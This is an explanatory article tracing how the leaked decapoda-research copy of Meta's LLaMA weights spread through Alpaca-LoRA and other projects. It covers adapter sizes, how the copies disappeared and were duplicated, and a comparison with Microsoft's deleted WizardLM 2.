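Many people got LLaMA from decapoda-research because they were following the instructions for Alpaca-LoRA, a popular fine-tuning project. A developer called tloen published Alpaca-LoRA on 13 March 2023, the day Stanford announced Alpaca.

### How the copy became a default

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. The group published the examples and the method but withheld the finished weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also ran a public demo, then closed it because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

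Anyone who wanted their own Alpaca therefore needed a copy of LLaMA and the hardware to train it. tloen used LoRA, which made it possible to train the model in a few hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. tloen took the weights from decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf.

tloen made that choice within three hours of the project's first commit. The commit log shows the first commit at 2:34 pm Pacific time and a change to the program for running the model at 5:23 pm, with the message "decapoda". That evening, tloen's to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

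By mid-April, tloen's instructions included the repository's name in the commands for training a model and for running one, with or without Docker, a tool that packages a program with the other software it needs. Anyone who pasted one of these commands into a terminal would download the leaked weights without searching for them. tloen had also used the copy to train the project's official adapter on 26 March.

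According to tloen's instructions, Hugging Face also granted graphics processors for the project's public demo, which loaded the decapoda-research copy. Clement Delangue had warned users against uploading LLaMA weights, but the company evidently did not object to a demo that used them.

tloen considered the results comparable to Stanford's. The published sample answers support this, although there are only a few of them and they are not all flattering. Asked about the king of France in 2019, both Alpaca and Alpaca-LoRA named Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI's model pointed out that France is a republic.

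The instructions linked to more than 30 adapters by other people, for all four sizes of LLaMA, with the warning "download at own risk". They also linked to a project that had trained adapters on machine-translated examples in six Iberian languages, including Basque and Asturian. Some of these adapters may not have used decapoda-research's copies.

The decapoda-research name also appeared outside chatbot projects. One research project on GitHub is about pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Its commands for removing half the weights include decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf. Another Hugging Face user had planned to upload LLaMA but instead left a note linking to decapoda-research's repository as the one "that does it all". The account's popularity probably discouraged some rival uploads in this way, at least early on.

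PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, also records the base model's name automatically, in a small settings file it writes when a developer saves an adapter. Hugging Face later ran a program that read these files and proposed adding the name to each adapter's public description. In one proposal, Hugging Face's *Librarian Bot* suggested listing decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf as the base model of the adapter chocky18/alpaca7B-lora.

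These labels are evidence that people used the copy, but they would not give a reliable count. In the description of *llama7B_alpaca-lora*, for example, the field that the program filled in contains decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf, but the author wrote that they trained huggyllama/llama-7b, so one of the two must be wrong. The field also leaves out people who ran the model without publishing anything.

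### What an adapter leaves out

The size of an adapter follows from its settings. In one of tloen's example commands, LoRA changes two tables in each of the model's 32 layers: the query table and the value table, which produces the information that each word passes on to others. Each table measures 4,096 by 4,096. With A and B eight numbers wide (a "rank" of 8), the adapter contains

2 tables × 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 4,194,304 numbers,

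or about 0.06 per cent of the 6.7 billion in the full model. At 16 bits per number, that is 8.4 megabytes. A complete 7B model at the same precision takes up 13.5 gigabytes, as in mamachang, in *llama-7b-sagemaker-feature-processing*, which is about 1,600 times as much.

Published adapters fit this calculation, although many developers saved them at 32 bits, which doubles the size. rtbgeen posted one of 16.8 megabytes, exactly what the formula gives. The repository is named decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf, so it looks like a copy of the whole model, but it contains only the adapter and a short program. The official adapter, tloen's *alpaca-lora-7b*, is 67.2 megabytes. According to its model card, tloen used a rank of 16 and changed four tables per layer, which makes four times as many numbers.

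Developers could therefore share a fine-tune without distributing LLaMA itself. Users still needed the base model, and they usually got it from the repository named in the settings file.

There was a way to avoid this. tloen included scripts that combined an adapter with its base model to make a new set of full weights:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original table, r is the rank and α sets the strength of the change. With tloen's example values of 16 for α and 8 for r, the script adds twice BA. The merged model works by itself, but it is as large as LLaMA, and anyone who publishes it is distributing an altered copy of Meta's weights. Merged models still worked after decapoda-research's repositories went offline, but people using adapters could no longer download the base model from there.

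### When the repositories disappeared

The latest good evidence that the 7B repository was still available is from 30 May 2023, when linhvu duplicated it. The earliest known failure is from 29 October 2023, so the repository went offline between those dates.

The October date comes from an error message on a broken demo, one of many small user-made web applications on Hugging Face that loaded decapoda-research's copy when they started. Once the repository was missing, these applications stopped, and visitors instead saw "Repository Not Found" and a second line with the repository's name and the words "is not a local folder and is not a valid model identifier".

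The messages have no ordinary date, but each includes a request number beginning "Root=1-". According to the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the next eight characters give the time of the request in seconds since the start of 1970, written in base 16. In the earliest message, from a demo on Hugging Face, those characters are 653eca74, which is 1,698,613,876 seconds, or 21:11 UTC on 29 October 2023. The server's software generates the number, so it is better evidence than a user's memory of when something broke.

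Other messages can be dated in the same way:

| Date of request | What failed | Missing copy |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2023 | A demo on Hugging Face | 7B |
| 1 November 2023 | A demo on Hugging Face | 7B |
| 2 November 2023 | A demo on Hugging Face | 7B |
| 11 December 2023 | A demo on Hugging Face | 13B |
| 12 December 2023 | A demo on Hugging Face | 7B |
| 7 March 2024 | Alpaca-LoRA's own demo on Hugging Face | 7B |
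| 29 January 2025 | A demo on Hugging Face | 7B |

A demo loads the model when it starts, so one that ran for months without a restart would have kept working after the repository disappeared. Each date is therefore the latest that the failure could have begun. Three failures in five days may mean that the repository had disappeared shortly before, or that Hugging Face restarted many demos that week.

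The January 2025 message also shows that nobody had published a new public repository under the 7B copy's name by then. If someone had, old programs would have downloaded whatever it contained, unless their developers had also specified a commit.

### Who might have removed them

dustydecapod could have deleted the repositories or made them private, or Hugging Face could have removed them, with or without a request from Meta. The error message does not distinguish between these possibilities. It even suggests that the user may have mistyped the name or forgotten to log in to a private repository. No known statement from dustydecapod, Hugging Face or Meta explains what happened.

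The case that Meta caused the disappearance is weak, since the 7B copy was still up more than two months after the later of Meta's two known requests. Meta may have complained privately in the summer of 2023, and the senators' letter of 6 June gave it a new reason to do so. But if Meta had wanted LLaMA off the site, it would probably also have complained about the duplicates, which stayed up even though several have "decapoda-research" in their names and were easy to find with a search.

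The same point makes a general clean-up by Hugging Face less likely. Hugging Face had also subsidised a demo that used the copy. It could still have acted against this one account for a reason that did not apply to the duplicates.

The remaining possibility is that the owner, who had apparently lost interest, removed the copies. In the log that baffo32 preserved, dustydecapod's last change to the files is from 9 March. Mora corrected the page of a replacement that its author had opened because "many pull requests are not merged yet in decapoda's repo". At least two sizes were missing by December, which fits the owner closing or emptying the account, but also fits the host suspending it. By then Meta had released Llama 2 on easier terms, so an owner worried about legal trouble had less reason to keep the old weights up. The surviving evidence is circumstantial and does not settle the question,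 but removal by the owner is somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

### Duplicates and replacements

Much of the dependent code was easy to repair because other accounts hosted the same weights. A user could replace decapoda-research's name with another account's and run the program again. An adapter trained on one correct conversion should work with any other, since the base weights are the same in both.

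Many people did not know this or had no reason to go back to old projects. In July 2026 the page for medanis13's *alpaca-anis* still displayed sample code that loaded the missing repository, and in September 2026 so did the page for the adapter that the Librarian Bot had labelled. Hugging Face generates this code automatically from the recorded base model, so it still contains the old name. *Alpaca LoRa 7B* had warned that the model was for research only and linked to the licence file in decapoda-research's repository. After the repository disappeared, readers could no longer use that link to look up the terms.

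The most prominent replacement was huggyllama's 7B copy, published on 3 April 2023 according to Featherless, a company that runs models for customers. Alpaca-LoRA began to recommend it while decapoda-research's copy was probably still online. A later version of tloen's code required users to name a base model and gave huggyllama/llama-7b as the example. The accompanying message mentions a new tokenizer and compatibility with the latest Transformers, so the faults in decapoda-research's settings files had already given developers a reason to switch.

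Some users also suspected that the weights differed. In *Different results with llama-7b weights*, dcaffo gave the huggyllama and decapoda-research copies the prompt "Hello my name is". huggyllama's copy continued with a sentence about a student called Katie, while decapoda-research's kept repeating the prompt. dcaffo wondered whether huggyllama had fine-tuned its copy. Someone replied that decapoda-research's conversion was out of date, or that the difference might come from the randomness in how models choose words. One prompt is not enough to decide between these explanations. The faulty tokenizer settings could also have caused the repetition by putting the wrong token at the start of the prompt.

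Both yahma and huggyllama (in *llama-65b*) told people to use their copies only if Meta had already approved them. Featherless repeats the condition in its description of the 7B version. In practice, the condition relied on users' honesty. tloen's program could load the 7B copy by name without checking whether Meta had approved the user.

The condition may have given huggyllama some protection, since Meta would have been complaining about a page whose stated terms already excluded people without approval. But decapoda-research's licence file had also described restrictions, and there is no evidence that the difference in wording explains why huggyllama lasted longer.

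Several copies were still around in 2026:

| Copy | Published | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| huggyllama/llama-65b | Not stated | Online in March 2026, with 1,972 downloads in the previous month, according to huggyllama's page |
| huggyllama/llama-7b | 3 April 2023 | Listed by Featherless in April 2026 |
| yahma/llama-7b-hf | 8 April 2023 | Online in June 2026, with about 297,000 downloads on Hugging Face's counter |
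| baffo32/decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf | 10 April 2023 | Listed by Featherless in April 2026 |
| lemiao/decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf | 30 May 2023 | Listed by Featherless in July 2026 |

The date for yahma's copy is the date of its last update. A listing on Featherless is weaker evidence than a page on Hugging Face, because Featherless could keep offering a model after the original repository was gone. *LLaMA Model Card*, another copy of the 7B version, was online in August 2026.

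The download figures may not reflect how many people used the copies. yahma's 13B copy had only 35 downloads on the same page where the 7B copy had 297,000, and it is hard to believe that thousands of times as many people wanted the smaller version of a three-year-old model. Automated tests and cloud machines that start afresh can download the same files repeatedly, so a few programs could account for most of the total. In February 2025, a list compiled by Falis-EPG in *llhama* showed 17,200 downloads for the baffo32 duplicate, some of which may also have come from old scripts with a corrected repository name.

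At least one person made that correction in someone else's text. A model card on Hugging Face reproduces tloen's description of the official Alpaca-LoRA adapter, including the training settings, but names baffo32's duplicate as the base model instead of the decapoda-research original that tloen used. A reader could repeat the training with the edited command, but the command may well misstate where the adapter came from.

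### WizardLM 2

Microsoft had a similar experience in April 2024 with a model it had published itself, WizardLM 2. Its researchers deleted the model a few hours after releasing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it, and they reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

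Unlike Meta, Microsoft controlled the original repository, so it could delete WizardLM 2 without asking anyone, and it did so within hours. Users had months to duplicate decapoda-research's copies. The outcome was still much the same, because a single complete download is enough to start a new repository. The main difference for users was that little code could come to depend on Microsoft's repository before it disappeared, whereas developers had months to write decapoda-research's name into their programs.
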